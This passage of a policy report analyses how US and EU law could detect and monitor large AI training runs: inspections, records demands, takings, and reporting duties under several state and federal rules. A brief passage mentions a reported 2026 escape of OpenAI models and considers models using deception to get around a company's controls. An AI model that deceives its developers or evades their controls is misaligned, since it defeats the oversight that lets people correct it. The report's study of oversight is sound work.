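Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the computation it needs. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, whether in one building or in fifty buildings with 640 each. Satellites might miss all fifty buildings, but a register of chips with location checks would still include the chips inside them. Cloud providers could also compare their records and notice that one customer was running all the parts. Ansari says detection is difficult unless providers share information, which suggests that regulators should include sharing in any rule.

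Snapshots would also still work well. If each provider trained the model a little further and passed it on, all but the first would start with a partly trained model, and an inspector could ask where it had come from. Spreading training out is therefore a serious problem for anyone watching buildings or network traffic, but less of one for a system that tracks the chips and their records. But such a system would take years to build, and until then a developer with many small sites would have an advantage over inspectors.

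### Would it help if the government owned the building?

Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and belongs to the US government. It runs climate models and simulations of materials, and researchers have used it to train AI models. Although Frontier is publicly owned, people outside see only a building using a lot of electricity, whichever of these jobs it is running.

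Officials know more, mainly because the laboratory runs the machine. Researchers apply for time on it and describe their projects, and software records who used which processors and for how long. A private cloud provider keeps much the same records. The records do not automatically show that a researcher is doing what the application described. In 2014 the National Science Foundation's inspector general reported that a researcher had misused foundation-supported supercomputers at two universities, using more than $150,000 worth of computing time to produce bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

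Even if the government owned every AI datacentre and could send in an inspector without asking permission, the inspector would still have to work out what the chips were doing.

Datacentres in orbit would separate the two problems even more clearly. In late 2025 Starcloud, an American start-up, put an H100 on a satellite and used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. In January 2026 SpaceX applied for permission to launch up to a million datacentre satellites. Google also plans to test its AI chips in orbit.

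Space is at least as public as the sky. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim any part of it. The US military publishes the orbits of most satellites, and amateurs with telescopes work out many of the rest, so anyone could know where an orbiting datacentre was at almost any moment and estimate its power from the size of its solar panels. But they would not know whether it was training a model or answering requests unless the operator told them, as Starcloud did by announcing what it had trained. Satellites can exchange data by laser, in beams so narrow that a receiver on the ground would usually pick up nothing, and operators can encrypt whatever they send down by radio.

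The satellite would still be private property, and the country that registered it would keep jurisdiction over it under the treaty. The United States could therefore require an American operator to report its training runs in orbit. It would have to rely heavily on those reports and on whatever it could verify through the chips, because an inspector could not easily visit.

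## Can US officials enter a private datacentre or search its records?

Officials can enter a private datacentre without the owner's consent, but normally only if a law authorises the inspection and a judge approves it. Records are easier to get, because an agency with the legal power to do so can demand them in writing, as long as the owner has a chance to object. These limits come from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes.

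### A locked warehouse and a plumbing firm

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). During a routine citywide inspection, a fire inspector asked to enter a locked warehouse. The inspector had no warrant and no particular reason to expect a fire hazard. The owner refused, and a court gave him a suspended $100 fine.

The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that officials need a warrant to force their way into the parts of a business that are closed to the public, even for an administrative search, which is done to check compliance with regulations rather than to find evidence of a crime. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, noted that Seattle had made more than 85,000 fire inspections of commercial and industrial buildings in 1965. He expected magistrates to approve the warrants without real scrutiny.

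In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a federal agency. Ferrol "Bill" Barlow ran an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. In September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked to inspect his employees' work area. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant, and the inspector didn't have one. The statute allowed inspectors to enter without a warrant, but the Court ruled five to three that this provision was unconstitutional.

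The government argued that owners would hide violations while an inspector got a warrant. The Court replied that most owners would consent, and that a judge could issue a warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector could still arrive unannounced.

These warrants are also much easier to get than the ones police need. An agency can get one without showing that anyone has broken a rule, if it shows that it chose the business under a neutral plan. The plan might be based on the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wants to carry out inspections. An AI agency could plan to visit the 20 largest datacentres once a year, or pick sites at random from a register.

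The warrant also limits the search. A judge could let an inspector count the chips and read the power logs but not copy the model. The Court was particularly wary of open-ended document searches, and it rejected OSHA's claim that inspectors could read any record related to an inspection without a warrant.

Without a warrant, the Court wrote, an inspector "stands in no better position than a member of the public". The inspector may therefore look at a datacentre from the road or the air but may not go in. Employees can still tell the agency what they see at work.

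### Industries that inspectors can enter without a warrant

"Closely regulated" industries are an exception. The Court recognised this for liquor and gun dealers in the early 1970s, reasoning that people who enter such a business know inspectors will come.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to mines. A federal inspector had gone to a company's stone quarries in Wisconsin to see whether it had corrected 25 safety violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, refused to let the inspection continue without a warrant.

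The Court sided with the government. Mining had a notorious safety record, and the statute required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, under published standards, so owners knew what to expect. The statute also prohibited forced entry. If an owner refused an inspection, the government had to go to court, where the owner could ask the judge to protect trade secrets or other private matters.

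Quarries had come under federal inspection only in 1966, and Dewey's company argued that the exception to the warrant requirement applied only to industries with a long history of regulation. The Court disagreed, saying this would rule out warrantless inspections of new industries with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power. Justice Potter Stewart objected that owners can hardly consent to rules made after they entered the business. He warned that Congress could now avoid the Fourth Amendment one industry at a time by calling each one dangerous and regulating it heavily.

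The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) set out the test that courts now use. Five plainclothes police officers had visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles and parts. He had neither. They checked identification numbers in the yard and found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen. The Court upheld the search, six to three. Even in a closely regulated industry, it said, a warrantless inspection is reasonable only if:

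- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work;
- the statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

New York had added its inspection rule only in 1979, but the Court treated car junkyards as a new branch of the scrap trade, which New York City had regulated for at least 140 years.

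The exception looked likely to keep growing until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* in 2015. Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel operator who refused could get six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Motel owners sued, and the Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to hand over the records on demand.

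The city argued that hotels were closely regulated. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to meet health standards, but so did many other businesses, and hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous". Little wrote in *Opinion analysis*, published on the day of the decision, that the Court appeared to have narrowed the exception.

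### Would AI datacentres count as closely regulated?

The government's best case would start with *Dewey* and its remark about nuclear power. If Congress found that the largest training runs could produce models capable of mass harm, it could regulate them before any disaster, even though the industry is young. A law with a high compute threshold would cover only a handful of companies, whereas the OSHA statute covered almost every employer in the country. The law could also fix the number of inspections and specify what inspectors may examine. The government could also argue that inspections must be unannounced, because an operator can stop a run or delete a log in seconds.

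Lower courts have recognised closely regulated industries beyond the list of four. In 2016, a year after *Patel*, the Seventh Circuit upheld a federal rule requiring many truck drivers to use devices that automatically record their driving hours, reasoning that trucking is closely regulated.

A datacentre owner would answer that AI is not regulated the way mines are. No federal agency licenses training runs or routinely inspects them, and general rules on generators or workplace safety would not make datacentres a closely regulated industry, just as health standards did not make hotels one. The owner could also compare the building to a hotel, since it holds many customers' work, most of it harmless. Unlike a mine, which can kill the people in it on any day, a training run poses a danger that depends on what the model turns out to be able to do and how people use it.

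The owner's strongest argument is that inspectors don't need to act without a warrant. Stolen car parts can pass through a junkyard in a day, but a large training run lasts for weeks, which leaves plenty of time to get a warrant. A judge can issue it in secret, so getting one does little to warn the owner. The city in *Patel* argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to object, but the Court rejected the argument because a government could make it about any record.

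As the law stood in December 2026, the owner would probably win. A detailed statute could change that, but Congress would take an unnecessary risk by relying on the exception, because an agency that watches a few dozen sites would need only a few dozen warrants a year.

### Lobster boats and live tracking

All these inspections were visits. The closest case to live monitoring is the First Circuit's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025), about lobster boats in Maine. Since late 2023, the state has required lobstermen with federal permits to carry a GPS tracker that records the boat's position once a minute. The tracker must stay on whenever the boat is in the water, even when it is tied up or being used for pleasure. One aim is to protect right whales, which get tangled in fishing lines.

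Frank Thompson and other lobstermen sued over the tracking of their boats. Maine admitted that the tracking was a search, but the court upheld it under the *Burger* test. The court described the searches as "minimally intrusive, and sufficiently clear in both timing and scope" (Noyes, 2025, *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*). Thompson has since asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

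The case shows that a court can accept constant electronic monitoring of a business without a warrant. But it supports AI monitoring less than it appears to, because the lobstermen had conceded in the lower court that their industry was closely regulated, and the First Circuit held them to that concession. An AI company would first contest whether its own industry is closely regulated. The tracker also reports only a boat's location, which anyone nearby can see, while a device that reported what chips were calculating would reveal far more.

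### The chance to object

*Patel* matters more for its rule about records. The Court held that, except in closely regulated industries and emergencies, a business must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for records before it faces any penalty for refusing. The Court struck down the Los Angeles law because it let police arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing.

The power to demand records is not hard to provide. An agency that has it can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand for particular records, without first going to a judge or showing that anyone has broken a rule. If the business objects, a judge or an administrative law judge decides whether it must comply. The demand must be relevant, specific and not too burdensome. *Patel* cites a 2002 Justice Department count of about 335 separate powers of this kind in the federal government.

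An agency that wanted the power logs for one building from March to May would send a subpoena, and the company could comply or challenge it. If officials reasonably suspected that the company would alter the logs in the meantime, they could probably secure them until the hearing, since the Court said police could guard a hotel's register in that situation. A demand for "all records about AI" would be much easier to challenge. The decision also left in place hotels' duty to keep a register.

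### Records that a cloud provider holds

When a developer rents its chips, officials might go to the cloud provider instead. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment claim over information they have given to a bank or telephone company, because they took the risk that the company would pass it on. Under that reasoning, officials can easily get a provider's billing records.

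*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this rule. Investigators looking into a series of robberies had used a court order, which required less evidence than a warrant, to obtain 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court ruled five to four that obtaining the records was a search and generally required a warrant, because they gave a detailed history of where Carpenter had been. The Court said it was not disturbing the older cases on bank and telephone records.

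*Chatrie*, the Court's 2026 decision on phone location data, went further. It dealt with only a few hours of data, held by a technology company rather than a phone network, as the UNC School of Government explains. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss says the decision settles much of the uncertainty about location data stored in the cloud.

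Neither case expressly protects a company's computing bill. A record that a developer rented 50,000 chips in May looks more like a bank statement than the phone location records in *Carpenter*. Minute-by-minute logs of each chip's activity are closer to those location records, although a corporation has a weaker claim to privacy than a person does.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, is a more definite obstacle. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes those that rent out AI chips. They may not simply volunteer a customer's records to the government, except in cases such as an emergency or with the customer's consent. The Act sets different requirements for different kinds of information:

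| Information | Example from a training run | What officials generally need |
|---|---|---|
| Basic customer details | Who rented the chips, since when, what type of service, how they paid | A subpoena |
| Other records about the customer | How many chips each job used, and how much data they exchanged | A court order based on specific facts, or a warrant |
| Content | Code, training data, the model itself | In practice, a warrant |

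The court order is available only when the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, so a regulator could not use it for routine checks. Egan and Heim proposed a running total of each customer's computing, but a provider also could not send those totals to the government unless Congress authorised it or the customer agreed. Congress could authorise it with a short amendment.

The Act does not stop an agency from subpoenaing the developer directly. It also does not cover a developer that trains models in its own datacentre and offers no computing to the public, although the Fourth Amendment still applies.

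### When the government would have to pay

A lawful inspection can still be a taking, for which the government must pay. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a cable television company had installed a cable and small metal boxes on the roof of Jean Loretto's apartment building in New York. State law required landlords to allow this, usually for a single payment of $1. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however little space it uses.

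A government monitor bolted into a datacentre would have much the same legal status as the cable boxes in Loretto. If datacentre space rents for around $200 a month per kilowatt, the government would owe only about $2,400 a year for a monitor that draws one kilowatt. The owner might claim more if the monitor slowed the chips down.

The Court also said that its decision did not affect a state's power to make landlords install smoke detectors, mailboxes and the like, and that the case might have been different if Loretto had owned the cable equipment. An agency could therefore avoid most of the problem by ordering the datacentre's owner to buy and run an approved meter.

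A counter built into every new AI chip would be even easier to defend against a takings claim. The buyer would own it along with the rest of the chip, as a driver owns a car's seat belts, and nobody would be occupying the building. A rule that forced owners to alter chips they had already bought would be more open to challenge, especially if it made the chips much less useful. Even if a built-in counter avoided a taking, using it to send readings to the government would probably still count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, as Maine admitted its boat tracking did.

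A government rule that lets people enter private property can also be a taking. California had given union organisers the right to visit farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was a taking because it took away the owners' right to keep others out. The length of the visits affected only how much compensation the state owed.

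Chief Justice John Roberts listed several exceptions, without which that rule would make many government inspections expensive. A search that satisfies the Fourth Amendment does not count as taking property. The government may also require access in return for a permit or licence if the inspection is related to the permit's purpose and proportionate to the risk. He expected most health and safety inspections to meet these conditions, and his examples included inspections of drug factories and nuclear material.

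### Watching one run for 60 days

In a hypothetical case, a company plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP in its own datacentre, using about 48,000 H100s for 60 days. An inspector wants to be in the building for the whole run, with monitors on the power supply and the network.

**If no statute authorises inspections**, the inspector can only ask the company for access. It might agree, as OpenAI did with its outside assessors. If it refuses, a judge cannot issue an administrative warrant, because there is no inspection law to enforce. Police could get a criminal warrant if they had good evidence of a crime, but training a large model is not a crime. Officers may enter without a warrant in an emergency, for example if models in the building were attacking a hospital's network, but they could not stay for two months on that basis.

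**With a statute**, the agency could apply for a warrant. Congress might authorise monitoring of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the agency might choose one in five of them by lot. The warrant would name the building, the dates and the readings to be taken, and could exclude the code and the model. The main difficulty would be the length of the inspection. The inspections in *See*, *Barlow's* and *Dewey* were short visits, and the Supreme Court has never approved one that lasted two months. A judge might grant the 60 days in stages, or allow the monitoring equipment to stay but not the inspector.

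The company would also ask to be paid for the access. Sixty days of round-the-clock access is 1,440 hours, four times the 360 hours a year at issue in *Cedar Point*. The government's best answer is that a search under a valid warrant takes no property. The government would have a simpler case if the statute required the company to install its own meters and send in the readings, with an occasional visit to check them.

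**With a licence**, the company would agree before the run began to be monitored. *See* did not rule out licensing schemes that require an inspection before a business opens, and in *Burger* the Court repeated its view that a gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that inspectors will come. A licence could specify the 60 days, the readings and who may see them, which would also help the statute meet the *Burger* test.

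But there would be limits on the conditions Congress could attach. The Animal Legal & Historical Center describes an appeals court decision reviving a claim that a state had unlawfully required people to give up Fourth Amendment rights to get a licence. The court decided only that the state had not yet shown that its warrantless inspections were lawful. An AI company could bring a similar claim, and also argue that using its own computers is an ordinary use of property, not a favour from the government. Power and network readings during a very large training run would be fairly easy to justify as a condition, but unlimited access to the company's code would not be.

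US officials could therefore monitor private datacentres under certain conditions. The main thing still missing is an act of Congress, which aviation also needed. FAA inspectors may enter private hangars and offices that airlines own or lease because federal rules make access a condition of the airline's operating certificate.

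## Can companies be made to report their training runs?

US officials required some companies to report their large training runs for about a year, until January 2025, and the European Union requires such reports now. As of December 2026, no US law requires a company to tell anyone that a run is under way. Congress could pass such a law, and the main constitutional difficulties would come from publishing the reports, not from private ownership of the machines.

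Such a report would resemble a filed flight plan. A developer would state in advance where a run would take place, how much compute it would use and when it should finish.

### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups:

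- Companies developing the most powerful models, or showing an intent to, had to report any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it. They also had to report who held the finished model and how it performed in safety tests.
- Anyone who acquired, developed or owned a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

Until the Commerce Department chose other limits, the first duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The second applied to clusters in a single datacentre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. With 16-bit numbers, this meant roughly 100,000 H100s. If such a cluster ran at 40% of its peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

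10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster a third as large could finish the same run in about 90 days, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. The cluster reports would therefore have covered mainly the sites easiest to find from the air. The government would have depended on developers to report runs anywhere else.

The order also required the Commerce Department to propose a rule that would have made cloud providers name any foreign customer who used their machines for a training run above 10^26 FLOP on a cluster of this size. This was the only part of the scheme in which someone other than the developer would have reported the run, but it left out American customers. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 and never finished it.

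Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to require the developers' reports. The act lets the president demand information to study whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment were building AI into aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software, so officials needed to know who could produce advanced models and how reliable and secure those models were.

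That is a good argument for a census of developers and clusters. It is less convincing for permanent reporting on safety tests, which looks more like regulating a product than studying an industry. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

### A flight plan filed four times a year

The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would have to email the department if its plans for the next six months included a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP or a new cluster above the size threshold. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

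A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. The department thought that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Officials would usually have learned of a run before it ended, because companies plan large runs well ahead. But a company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May, and finished it by early July, would not have had to report it until 15 July. Few companies could have finished a large run that quickly in 2024, but by late 2026 a site like Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days. A new rule would work better if it required notice before each run, as the FAA does for each airline flight.

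Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, questioned the use of computing thresholds to decide who had to report. A threshold is a crude measure of danger, but it is easier to defend as a reason to require a short notice than as a reason to block a model, because a company that reports unnecessarily loses only some staff time.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development, but criticises it for not requiring particular safety tests. This omission matters less for monitoring, because reporting a training run, like filing a flight plan, is separate from inspecting for safety.

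President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never adopted the permanent rule. The scheme lasted less than 15 months. A later president could try to revive it under the same Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers, but the next president could end it just as quickly.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

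State laws now impose most of the reporting duties on American AI developers. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. But the company does not have to announce that it has started.

A developer's first public report is due when it releases the model to others. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of its risk assessments. The required items do not include the amount of compute.

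State officials might hear of a model earlier through a second duty, which requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They cover the use of models, so a developer could leave out a training run that had not yet produced a usable model. The state's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, takes these summaries and incident reports but has no category for training runs.

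Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. An escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026 would not clearly qualify. If it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have to report it only if the models had used deception to get around the company's controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

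The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* comes closest to requiring registration before training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. The penalty for not filing is up to $1,000 a day.

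The disclosure statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but no information about its training runs. Similarly, an entry in the FAA's aircraft registry lists an owner but not the owner's flights. The law also does not cover a model that a company trains in Texas and has not yet used or released in New York.

However, the law creates an office in the state's financial regulator and lets it consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could try to require notice of each large run. A developer might argue that only the legislature can add that duty, but going through the office is probably the easiest way to get run-by-run reporting from an existing state law.

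Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must also send regular summaries of internal-use risks to the state's emergency management agency and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York.

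The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, developers will need a disclosure statement on file from the start. An auditor could well come across an unannounced run, but would be checking whether the company is obeying the Act, which does not require it to announce runs.

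Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. But the fines are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with just over $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation. Fines of this size may be enough to make companies file reports on time, but they would not deter a company that badly wanted to hide a run.

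### Federal action since the revocation

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than on their compute.

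A developer may ask about a model still under development, so officials could learn of some runs early. But developers do not have to take part, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei urged the government in a June essay to go further and make testing mandatory.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out. It also mentions that the administration took the much tougher step of requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Just Security's essay *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses this episode. The suspension shows that officials will use compulsion when they are worried enough, but because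 people were already using the model, it doesn't show that officials would have known about it during training.

The administration and some members of Congress have tried to override the state laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025). That December, Trump signed an order calling for a single national policy and setting up a task force to challenge state laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that overriding the state laws will take a bipartisan deal in Congress.

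Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a possible deal in June 2026, a 269-page discussion draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and make the leading companies open their models to scrutiny (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrows the freeze.

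The freeze would do less harm to the monitoring of training than to safety rules in general, because the states do not collect notices of training runs. The main loss would be New York's power to start collecting them.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American thresholds. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold.

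A company that plans a run two months ahead should notify the Commission before the run starts. But 70,000 H100s can complete 10^25 FLOP in four days, so a company that decided quickly could finish the run before the two-week deadline. The Act is also aimed at models for the European market, so a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research there would probably have no duty to notify.

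The Commission can follow up by demanding documents and other information under Article 91, and developers must keep a record of the compute, time and energy that training took. If the answers are inadequate, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.

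| Rule | Who must report | What and when | Would officials learn of a run before it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 and the 2024 proposal (revoked January 2025) | Developers with runs above 10^26 FLOP; owners of very large clusters | Plans for the next six months, every quarter | Usually |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A report at release; internal-risk summaries, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Only by chance |
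| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same companies | Similar reports; a statement identifying the company; incidents within 72 hours | Only by chance, unless the new office adds a rule |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar reports; incidents within 72 hours; yearly audits from 2028 | Only by chance |
| US order 14409 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Access for up to 30 days before release to other partners | If the developer chooses |
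| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP for the European market | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing they will | Often |

There has been little enforcement so far. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, but neither appears to have announced a penalty under these rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework promised. OpenAI denied it. The group could make this complaint because the model and the framework were both public. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice that a company had failed to report a run.

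### Would a reporting law take trade secrets?

The Fourth Amendment does not prevent ordinary reporting requirements. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling. It said agencies may check whether corporations are obeying the law even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". An AI company would have better arguments based on trade secrets and freedom of speech than on the Fourth Amendment.

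The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first give the EPA data on its safety. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million developing such data, objected to a law that let the EPA publish some of it and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret is property and that disclosure by the government can count as taking that property, because a secret's value depends on others not knowing it.

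Whether there was a taking depended on what the government had promised. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the government would have to pay if it broke that promise. After 1978, the law specified in advance how the EPA could use and disclose companies' data, so Monsanto could not claim a taking of data it submitted on those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

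The Court later limited this reasoning. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that farmers had to hand over part of their raisin crop as a condition of selling the rest. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the comparison with *Monsanto*, writing that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". An AI developer would argue that its models are not dangerous in the way pesticides are. Congress could strengthen the case that they are dangerous by setting out the evidence in the statute.

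Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck the requirement down as a taking. The companies objected to publication because it could give their recipes to competitors. They already gave the federal government a confidential list of ingredients that did not link them to particular brands.

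A developer could make the same objection if a state published the developer's training data and methods. It would have a weaker case against a confidential notice of a run's size and date, because officials would not make the information public. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the removal and keep the full version for five years.

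Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed a similar arrangement. Developers would describe a model's size, training methods, data and known abilities to the government in confidence, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. This is a clever way to enforce the rule against companies that sell their models, but it does nothing about a company that uses its model only internally.

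Keeping the reports confidential would also mean protecting them from hackers. The Congressional Research Service warned that sensitive details of models in federal systems could become a target. A regulator could limit the damage from a breach by not asking for the training methods.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A reporting law makes a company give the government, and perhaps the public, information it would rather keep private. But courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their business.

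This tolerance goes back to *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require this information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial", and because the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

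*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the disclosures that governments can require. California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Five of the nine justices sided with the clinics, because the notice was not about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a rule that unlicensed centres declare that they had no medical licence, because the state had not shown a real need for it and it was too burdensome. But the Court said it was not questioning ordinary health warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

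A number such as the FLOP in a training run is a fact about the company's own activity, while an account of how its model might cause a catastrophe involves much more judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and misinformation. An AI company could argue that the risk assessments in SB 53 resemble those reports, but it would have trouble arguing the same about a compute total.

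Keeping reports confidential would also help a reporting rule withstand a First Amendment challenge, because a company that reports privately to a regulator is not forced to say anything to its customers. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission which shares it held. The D.C. Circuit rejected its First Amendment challenge to giving the information to the commission alone, and said it was too early to rule on publication.

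xAI, now SpaceXAI, is testing both objections in court. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The company sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the requirement took effect, arguing that it took xAI's trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified its supposed secrets in enough detail. The ruling was only preliminary, so the company could still win. Even if it did, a confidential notice of training runs would be easier to defend than the law in this case, since that law requires publication and concerns the training data itself.

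### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

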